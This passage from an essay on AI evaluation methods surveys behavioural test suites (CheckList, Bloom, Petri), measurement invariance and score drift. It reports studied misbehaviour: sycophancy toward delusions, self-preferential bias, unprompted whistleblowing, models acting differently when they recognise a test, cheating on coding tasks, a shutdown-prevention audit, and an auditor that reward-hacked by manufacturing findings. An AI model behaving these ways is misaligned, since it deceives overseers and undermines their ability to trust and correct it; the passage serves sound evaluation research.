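The critics disagree about the solution. Freiesleben and Zezulka, Reynolds, and the AIMS Lab are among those who would fix tests by improving measurement. Their advice implies that a package should state its assumptions, check them on each new model and narrow its claim when a check fails. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations should rest on a theory of capability, and also proposes modeling those assumptions and their uncertainty explicitly.

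Others think that some findings are a person's judgement. Whether a model's apology sounds manipulative, or whether a result is worth pursuing, may be just what a competent person concludes after looking closely. A score can match that conclusion on familiar cases without measuring anything more basic. Collins's view that nobody can fully write down an experimental skill supports this position, although he was writing about physics.

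The two camps partly agree. The AIMS Lab also says that only experts, not statistics, can establish whether a test covers its subject. They disagree about whether experts can make that judgement once, when they write the package, or must make it again for every new model.

Evidence could settle much of this. The table lists the main points in dispute and the results that would favour each side.

| Question | Result that favours reruns | Result that favours the critics |
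|---|---|---|
| Does an unchanged test keep tracking the same property? | Its scores keep agreeing with a separately designed measure on newer models | The agreement weakens while the test still runs without errors |
| Can researchers tell a failed finding from a failed instrument? | Independent teams examine the same surprising result and reach the same diagnosis | Competent teams disagree, even after calibrating the test on the new model |
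| Do claims that survive many reruns also survive a different experiment? | Most do | Many fail once the prompts, data or method change |
| Do past results predict the next model's result? | Forecasts from the table match forecasts by people who have an explanation | The explanation predicts much better, especially for new architectures |
| Does rewarding packages narrow research? | Groups that adopt them spend the saved time on questions nobody has packaged | Their topics converge on whatever is easy to script |
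| Can a fixed decision rule replace a person's judgement? | On new models, the rule agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other | Experts still agree with each other, but the rule drifts away from them |

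## Behavioural test suites as statements about what models do

In a behavioural test, the adapter is simple, and most of the difficulty is in making the claim specific enough to test. A program can't test "this model understands negation" or "this model flatters its users" until somebody decides what to send the model and how to score its reply.

### CheckList's three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the software engineering practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Its tool, CheckList, is a grid with abilities such as handling negation or names as rows and three types of test as columns. One of the tasks it tested was sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral.

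A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and short word lists generate sentences such as "I didn't love the food", all of which are negative. Google's commercial model failed 76.4% of them.

An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's output. If the program replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, the predicted sentiment should stay the same. Google's model failed 20.8% of these cases.

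A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, when the program adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive, but with Google's model it did in 34.6% of cases.

The invariance and directional tests need no correct labels, because they compare a model's answers with each other, but they do need a rule for what counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored any shift of 0.1 or less in the model's score. Replying "I don't think that's right" to a correct answer is also an invariance test, since the objection adds no information and the answer should not change.

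Narrow tests like these can expose weaknesses that don't show up in a benchmark average. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly labelled over 91% of the benchmark sentences containing a negation. But BERT failed 74% of cases like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great," and RoBERTa failed 30%. The tests were also easy to repeat. Ribeiro and colleagues queried the commercial models in November 2019 and again in April 2020, and got similar results.

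Passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. For example, the commercial models all labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

Some failures also reveal little about a model. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from examples labelled only positive or negative, so they could not answer "neutral". The researchers instead counted any probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds as neutral. On sentences such as "The company is Australian", the two models then failed 94.6% and 81.8% of the time, while no commercial model failed more than 7.6% of the time. "Does not apply" would have been a more accurate result for BERT and RoBERTa, as it would have been for Mamba's induction score of zero.

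A suite also depends on its writers' imagination. In an experiment with 18 practitioners, those who worked unaided for two hours wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs.

### Questions written by models, and shared software

Language models can write some of the test questions. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes 154 sets of questions generated this way, many with yes-or-no answers. Because the possible answers were fixed, a program could score a model's responses without interpreting prose. Human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion back to them.

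Researchers also no longer need to write a separate adapter for each suite. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, a release of its testing framework Inspect, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model. The framework still needs upkeep as models change. The institute's *Changelog* (2026) for 31 October lists a fix for an error that stopped Claude models Inspect did not recognise whenever an agent's tools changed. Reruns on new models are likely to hit such faults, though this one at least produced a visible error.

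### How Bloom turns a description into a rate

A yes-or-no question can't show whether a model will gradually encourage a user's delusion over five turns of conversation. Bloom, the test generator that Anthropic released in December 2025, produces and scores whole conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour might appear.
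2. *Ideation.* A model invents scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the instructions that the tested model will receive, and any tools it can use.
3. *Rollout.* A model plays the user and simulates the tools. It tries to bring out the behaviour, and stops when it succeeds or runs out of turns.
4. *Judgement.* A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

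A configuration file, which Gupta and colleagues call the seed, holds the description, the examples, the choice of model for each stage, and settings such as the maximum number of turns. A seed can be very short. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, includes one for emotional attachment in *Petri Bloom*, a later version of the tool. That seed has two settings (ten scenarios, conversation only) and a two-sentence description of an assistant that secretly wants the user to become attached to it and steers conversations that way. Models write everything else, including the scoring guide.

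The main metric is the elicitation rate. If N conversations receive the scores s₁ to s_N, then

elicitation rate = (number of conversations with sᵢ ≥ 7) / N.

If scores of 7 or more count, five conversations scoring 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 give a rate of 40%. The 6 is treated the same as the 2, so a judge who is one point more generous would raise the rate to 60%. The cut-off also has to suit the scoring guide. The guides in Meridian Labs' version describe scores of 5 to 7 as a single band, which a cut-off of 7 would split.

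Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, running three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. For delusional sycophancy (validating a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs), Anthropic reported a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was 2% on this behaviour but between 42% and 74% on the other three, so a low rate on one behaviour is weak evidence of a low rate on the others.

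Gemini validated delusions in 88% of conversations where Claude Opus 4.1 played the user and had five turns to try to produce the behaviour. This figure does not measure how often Gemini does so in ordinary conversations with deluded users. The package therefore encodes a claim like "under this configuration, an interviewer who tries to bring out the behaviour succeeds this often". Gupta and colleagues say that the true frequency of a behaviour is generally unknown, so they had to validate the tool indirectly.

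### Fixed prompts and fresh scenarios

CheckList's saved tests stay the same, but Bloom generates new scenarios on each run by default. Even when two runs share a scenario, the conversations differ because the simulated user's replies depend on the tested model's output.

Fixed prompts allow a sharper comparison. Suppose models A and B have elicitation rates p_A and p_B, each measured on n scenarios. The variance of the measured difference is

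[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2c] / n,

where c is the covariance between the two models' results on the same scenario. If each model gets its own scenarios, c is zero. With 100 scenarios and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is then about 7 percentage points. If both models face the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.5, because some scenarios are hard to resist for any model, the standard error falls to 5 points. Matching that with separate scenarios would take 200 per model.

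Results from fixed prompts may depend on the prompts' wording, as Parikh's study of confident and tentative users showed, and later models may train on those prompts. Fresh scenarios cover more situations and are harder to memorise, but the researcher loses control over the details. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom's generated scenarios for any test in which exactly one word must change between cases.

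*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* examines how much repeated runs of the same scenario vary in Petri, a related Anthropic tool that also has a model improvise the test. The researchers ran 16 scenarios about code sabotage five times each. Under the default settings, the task, the chance to cheat and the amount of pressure changed between repeats, so each scenario was effectively five different tests on one topic. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan of the files, tools and instructions, the repeats became comparable, though they still diverged when the tested model made different choices.

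Saving the generated scenarios is a reasonable compromise. Meridian Labs' version of Bloom stores them as text files that people can edit and reuse, and overwrites them only when the user asks. The situations stay the same across runs, but the conversations can still develop freely. A developer can also use both kinds of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed evaluations for known risks and adversarial audits to stress-test the model.

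### How well Bloom's scores hold up

Gupta and colleagues first checked whether Bloom could detect behaviours they had planted. They gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and compared each altered model with the same model without the instructions. The judge could not see the instructions. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one in nine of the ten cases. For defending objects, the elicitation rate rose from almost zero to about 70%. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

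That is a good result on a fairly easy test. The hidden instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, so Bloom was looking for exactly what the model had been told to do. A habit picked up in training may not match any description so closely, and the model may also conceal it. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a harder benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed to expose models that the benchmark's designers had hardened against auditing.

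For the second check, which tested the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.75, GPT-5 0.47, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which probably gave those models an advantage.

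With only 40 transcripts, the usual 95% interval around the Spearman correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate, because a judge who scored every transcript two points too high would still have a perfect correlation but would push many conversations over the threshold of 7. The researchers therefore also compared low, medium and high scores. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, which is more reassuring for clear cases than for conversations near the threshold.

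The most worrying result for reruns is that scores can depend heavily on which model plays the user. Four different models played the user in 50 scenarios for each of three odd behaviours, with the same judge throughout. For one behaviour, cheerfulness that grows as the conversation goes on, the altered and unaltered models differed by only about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when the other models did. Someone who reran this package with GPT-5 in that role might conclude that the behaviour had almost disappeared, even though the tested model was the same.

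The model that writes the scenarios also affects the test. When asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. A package that names only the tested model and the behaviour is therefore incomplete. If a developer withdraws the model serving as interviewer or judge, someone has to recalibrate its replacement on models whose results are already known.

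### A ranking recovered on a different scale

Gupta and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published finding. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports on the model's testing, compared four Claude models for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is the model's own. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. Using Bloom, Gupta and colleagues ranked the four models in the same order.

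The absolute values differed because the two methods measured different quantities. The system card reported how much more often a model chose an option when the option carried that model's name. Bloom reported the share of all conversations in which the model preferred its own option, including cases where it might have chosen that option anyway. A package would have reported a failure here if its expected result was the system card's percentages, but a pass if it was only their order.

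Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would produce this match about 4% of the time. But the researchers had given Bloom four example transcripts that copied the system card's setup, so the Bloom run was not the kind of independent second experiment that Drummond values most.

They then varied the configuration and measured whether the ranking survived, using Kendall's W. If m configurations each rank n models, then

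W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if every configuration gives the same order and 0 if the models' total ranks are all equal.

| Setting varied | Values tried | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
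| Reasoning effort of Bloom's own models | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The agreement in the last row could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21), so Anthropic's announcement was too generous to that row in describing the rankings as largely consistent. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three models changed. The safest claim to package is therefore "Sonnet 4.5 is the least biased of these four", but even that needs a caveat because responses from newer Claude models often include remarks that the model is being tested.

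### Petri, for exploring

Bloom is for measuring a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen, while Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for discovering which behaviours to measure. A researcher writes a short instruction, an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the tested model, and a judge scores the transcript for many behaviours at once. The example instruction in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* has the auditor play a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans.

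If the tested model declines, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. This is useful in a search, where one alarming transcript may be worth having however many attempts it took, but less suitable for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. Meridian Labs therefore leaves rollback on by default in *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri, and off by default in its version of Bloom.

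The first release of Petri had 111 instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 more and made the conversations look less like tests. Anthropic ran all 181 with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each model. Using several auditors and judges makes the average depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

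Even so, Anthropic treats the scores as mainly relative. A model's average for deception depends on how many of the instructions give it a chance to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. Suppose a model gets the maximum deception score of 1 on ten of the original 111 instructions and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.09. If none of the 70 new instructions offers a chance to deceive, its average drops to 0.055 although the model has not changed.

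The auditor can also distort the scores. Rosu and Wang trained an auditor with a reward based on Petri's measure of how concerning a transcript was, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A Petri score therefore depends on the instructions, auditor and judge as well as the tested model. A useful rerun has to include some older models alongside the new one, because the new model's score means little on its own.

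In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and said the transfer would help people see the results as neutral. That matters because Petri's published comparisons rank Anthropic's models against its competitors'. The examples in Meridian Labs' manuals still use Claude models as both auditor and judge, so some connection to Anthropic remains.

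Petri 3.0, which came out with the transfer, separated the auditor from the tested model so that users can change either one, and it works with Bloom. Some of its programming interfaces are incompatible with version 2.0, so Meridian Labs keeps the old version available for anyone who needs to repeat earlier work. The release notes, which run to version 3.0.9, include several fixes that matter for reruns. Petri now prints a warning if an audit ends without a single successful reply from the tested model. If the judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri records a refusal with no score instead of crashing. Both changes make it less likely that users will mistake a broken test for a valid result.

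Earlier auditors could write the opening words of the tested model's reply and let the model continue from there. Many leading models no longer allow this, so the current version turns the feature off by default. Scores from audits that relied on this feature have no exact equivalent on those models.

### Which claims a suite can hold

Rates and rankings suit this format well, provided that each rate is reported with its configuration and each ranking covers models that went through the same test. Explanations are harder to encode. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference when it reasoned for longer, because it noticed the conflict of interest in the transcripts and declined to judge its own option. The elicitation rate would also fall if the model had become a fairer judge, so the rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

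A suite can test some causes of a behaviour if it changes one factor at a time. Anthropic did this with Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model acting as an agent inside a fictional company reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. In the original scenarios, the company's leaders were complicit and the model had broad freedom to act. Removing that freedom had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5's average whistleblowing score from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Making the leaders innocent or the conduct harmless also lowered the scores, by smaller and more variable amounts.

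This supports the causal claim that, in this scenario, models report more when their instructions give them more freedom, but it doesn't explain why they report at all. Some tried to report even when the supposed offence was putting sugar in candy, which led Anthropic to suggest that they were following familiar story patterns rather than trying to prevent harm. The scores alone can't show whether that explanation is correct. Because the auditor improvises much of each conversation, other details may also change along with the factor under study.

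CheckList's older design is still the better template for a package meant to hold a causal claim. It uses two inputs that differ in one respect and a rule about how the outputs may differ. This can establish which part of the input a model responds to, but finding which components inside the model produce the response requires access to its internals.

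## Whether an unchanged test still measures the same thing on a newer model

A rerun puts a new model's score next to the scores of older models. The comparison is fair only if a given score means the same thing for all of them. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*: models that are equal in the underlying property should have the same chance of giving each response, whatever their generation. Let Y be a model's response to one test item, θ its level of the property and g its generation. Then

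P(Y = y | θ, g) = P(Y = y | θ)

for every possible response y. For anyone who already knows θ, learning the generation should not help to predict the response.

A test can be invariant even when one group of models scores higher than another. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models averaged 0.507. But among models with similar overall refusal ability, they found no item on which the two groups behaved differently.

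They did find such items when they compared developers. Matched for overall ability, 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models had different pass rates on 13 of the 398 items, which psychologists call differential item functioning. The number fell to one when Stewart and colleagues gave separate scores for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, plausibly because the single score mixes several properties. Reproducing a copyrighted text, for instance, depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. The narrower scores could also be hiding real differences between the developers, because they come from the same items being checked.

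A formula from the Stanford AIMS Lab helps to show what can go wrong in a rerun. It treats model i's response to item j as

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij,

where N_i is an unwanted influence on many items at once, such as a habit of wrapping answers in explanation, and z_ij is peculiar to the item. The weights λ_j and γ_j say how strongly the item depends on each. Averaged over all the items, the difference between a new model and an old one is

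change in score = λ̄ (θ_new − θ_old) + γ̄ (N_new − N_old) + noise.

A rerun gives only the total on the left. Construct drift occurs when the unwanted influence, rather than the property, comes to drive the score.

Developers have many chances to change N by accident. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't assume invariance between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. A model that has improved at law can overtake another on a broad knowledge test while being much worse at chemistry.

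### How a score changes its meaning

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Unequal models then get almost equal scores, though saturation does not in itself violate invariance, since equal models still get equal scores. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92% to 94% on three of the four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) looked for benchmarks that could still separate three recent GPT models. They tried 30 questions from each candidate and counted those that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, met this standard.

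When models score near the maximum on a test, the remaining differences between them may come from mistakes in the test. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top on the revised ones. For models that can solve nearly all the valid problems, the original score had largely come to measure agreement with a faulty answer key.

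To detect training on the test, the AIMS Lab suggests comparing a model's results on questions written before and after its training data cutoff, or on public questions and similar private ones. Another option is to reword the questions, but the results are easy to misread. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem, all with the same correct answer. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in the original and every rewording. This drop need not mean memorisation, because a model with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent rewordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. A better sign of training on the test would be a gap between the original wording and the *average* rewording that grows in newer models.

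Answer formats cause trouble because scoring programs usually mark unreadable replies wrong. Suppose an old model gives readable answers 98% of the time, and 70% of those are right. A new model gives readable answers only 80% of the time, but 85% of those are right. The old model would score 68.6% and the new one 68%.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 98% | 80% |
| Right, among readable answers | 70% | 85% |
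| Score, if unreadable answers count as wrong | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Score, if every unreadable answer was in fact right | 70.6% | 88.0% |

The ordinary score is flat, although accuracy on readable answers rose by 15 points. Reporting those 15 points as the real improvement would be just as wrong as reporting no change, because the new model may have given unreadable replies mainly to the hard questions. The last two rows show that the new model could be anywhere from 2.6 points worse to 19.4 points better. Someone has to read a sample of the unreadable replies to find out where in that range it falls. But a company whose software needs readable answers can use the 68.0% as it stands.

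Refusals raise the same problem, but their effect depends on the test. A model that becomes more cautious about everything will score better on a test of harmful requests and worse on a test of medical knowledge. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 the same 1,506 opinion-survey questions. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 23.4%. Any comparison of the two versions' opinions could use less than a quarter of the questions, and those are probably not a random sample.

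Sometimes the tested models stay the same and the models used to measure them change. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write the rewordings, check them and judge the answers. With their main choice of models, answers to an average of 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong under at least one rewording. When they replaced all three models, the average fell to 34.0%. As with ImageNet, the ranking was more stable than the average. The order of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98.

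### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users thought GPT-4 had got worse, and a paper seemed to confirm it. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions on several tasks. In one, they asked the model whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from about 98% to about 2%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was "getting dumber".

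Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the apparent collapse was mostly a change in the default guess.

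Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar flaw in the programming task. The test checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program, and the June version had started adding text around its code. The share of replies that ran fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems, but this did not show that the code itself had got worse. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which they expected to stay largely the same after the first stage of training, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change a great deal.

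Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown implies that the March version classified 98% of primes and 70% of composites correctly, so it was doing more than guessing "prime". But while Kapoor and Narayanan used products of two primes with no factor below 30, Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model could do fairly well on those by spotting even numbers and guessing "prime" for the rest, so the choice of numbers may still explain part of the result.

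Both teams observed another change, the clearest case of construct drift in the episode. The March version averaged 638 characters in reply to the step-by-step prompt, and the June version averaged about four. Asking for steps had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made no difference in June. The same prompt therefore measured answers given after written reasoning in March and immediate answers in June. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that the written reasoning was genuine, because the model listed possible divisors without dividing by them. Chen and colleagues examined eight replies and judged the logic mostly sound, apart from mistakes in arithmetic.

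Neither side defended the headlines. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that GPT-4 now needed slightly different prompts to show its old capability.

A package made from the first version of the primality test would have run without errors for years while recording which answer each new model tended to guess. But Kapoor and Narayanan found the flaw because Chen and colleagues had made their experiments easy to reproduce, and this is an argument for publishing packages in full.

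### Changes in score and changes in meaning

Two studies from 2026 measured how much scores change between model generations. The first, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt. This produced 40 comparisons between one generation and the next. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with the 2.2 expected from chance under a simple statistical model, and they fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons.

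The change in scores is good evidence against carrying an old score over to a new model, but not of construct drift, because the models themselves may have changed by that much. Fan and colleagues claim only that the scores changed, and they had altered four of the five standard tests.

Some of the larger changes look suspicious. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. One of the three prompts encouraged the model to reason before answering, but the program cut off every reply after 64 tokens and took the last answer letter in what remained. A model that had learned to reason at greater length might lose marks without being less truthful. Nobody can check this from the published results, because Fan and colleagues kept only totals for each test, not the answers to individual questions.

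In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, putting each question to each model 50 times. The questions covered graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following. Xu and Wu counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 points. As a check, they shuffled the labels that showed which model had given each answer, and at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles produced no false changes.

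In all three upgrade paths and on all three benchmarks, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. The mathematics score rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%.

This pattern is a problem for anyone who reads the score as the amount of one ability. If every question depended on a single ability, and in the same way for both models, a better model would do at least as well on every question. Reliable declines alongside reliable gains mean that at least one of those assumptions is false. Either the benchmark measures several abilities that changed in different directions, or some questions depend on incidental features of the models. The data cannot show which. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models' scores still had room to change, so the percentages do not apply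 to tests in general.

Their instruction-following results do show where a change came from. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score fell 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under a looser rule that ignores surface formatting. In 15,000 replies from each model, wrong answers barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534, while format failures rose from 771 to 1,352. If the benchmark is used to measure whether a model does what the user wants, the score fell without a change in that ability. But the benchmark is meant to test whether models follow exact instructions, and that ability may have declined.

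### How much anyone knew about the original test

To notice that a test has drifted, researchers need to know what it originally measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. These figures depend on judgement, and two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

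This is discouraging for anyone who wants to package an older benchmark. If nobody checked whether the score reflected the property on the original models, there is no baseline for measuring drift.

Comparing many benchmarks at once is one way to look for that link afterwards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) starts from two existing methods. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. When applied to language models, they tend to produce one dominant ability that is a stand-in for model size. Computer scientists have adapted scaling laws, which account for model size but leave out measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

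Kearns's structured capabilities model combines latent factor models with scaling laws by assuming that size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard of open models, it removed the dominant size factor and described the data more simply than the latent factor models did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

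This matters for reruns because newer models are often larger. If scores on a packaged test of careful reasoning rise with each generation and agree with scores on another reasoning test, the agreement could come from size alone, since larger models score higher on nearly every test. Kearns's method can help separate the effect of size from that of careful reasoning, but it needs many models, many benchmarks and the size of each model, which companies often keep secret. Fitting one statistical model to old and new systems together also assumes that the link between capability and score is the same for both. The method can improve the estimate of what a benchmark measures, but it does not test for invariance.

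### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness violates invariance and is especially hard to correct for. If two models would behave equally badly in real use, but only the newer one can tell that it is being tested and behaves well in the test, the newer one gets the better score. Awareness varies between generations. Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though still much less often than recent Claude models.

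For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways of making conversations look less like tests. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic, and researchers rewrote the scenario instructions by hand. On Claude models, the two together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3% relative to the original level, which would take a rate of 20% down to about 10.5%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the rewritten instructions alone by 21.7%. The researchers had tuned the changes against cases where the model *said* that it was in a test. They expect some effect on unspoken awareness but have no firm evidence of how large it is.

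After the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the likely reason was that some models never noticed the honeypots, which are opportunities to misbehave that the auditor plants in many scenarios. To make the honeypots less obvious, the researchers had moved them later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Anyone who compared scores from before and after the changes could have wrongly concluded that the models had become more restrained.

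*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on the tested model's own statements. A judge model is shown one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is how often the judge gets this wrong, so 50% would mean it cannot tell the two apart. In 50 audits about cheating on coding tasks, the rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything itself and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

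The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This could mean that suspecting a test has little effect on whether the model cheats. It could also mean that the audits were still not realistic enough, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario itself was strange. In an audit where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding them left the win rate near zero. Making the scenario more detailed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that version raised it by only about four more points. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, was also suspicious of real conversations that contained harmful requests. A package about dangerous requests may therefore never look ordinary to some models, whatever surrounds the requests.

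The evidence does not show that awareness of being tested always makes models look safer, so researchers cannot treat every test result as an underestimate of bad behaviour. In later work on Petri, the auditor drafted each move, had the tested model criticise its realism, and then revised it. Remarks about being tested fell by about half. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but fell slightly in GPT-5.5. One suggested explanation is that the revised conversations were more gradual and less overt, which may have made the Claude models easier to pressure while exposing GPT-5.5 to less harmful scenarios. If so, making the audit more realistic also changed what it tested, and no fixed correction for awareness will work across models.

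### Checks against drift

Several checks can catch drift, but each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an older "anchor" model with known results | Changes in the questions, the scoring code or the judge | Anything peculiar to the new model, such as training on the test |
| Positive control: a case that should score high | A test that can no longer detect the property | Forms of the property that differ from the planted one |
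| Negative control: a case that should score low | Credit for lucky guesses, or an oversensitive judge | Failures to detect the property |
| Item-level statistics | Faulty or saturated questions, and questions that move against the trend | A shift that affects every question equally |
| Reading transcripts | Unreadable answers, missed scenarios, ignored instructions | Rare problems, and awareness that the model does not mention |

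*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) shows why it helps to have an anchor, a model scored on both the old and new versions of a test. GPT-4's score on a benchmark of office tasks rose from 49% to 57% after the benchmark was corrected, although the model was the same. Without that comparison, people might have credited newer models with eight points of progress that came from fairer marking. Subtracting eight points from every newer model's score would still be risky, because the corrections help only models that were losing marks on the affected tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* compares only models tested on the corrected version.

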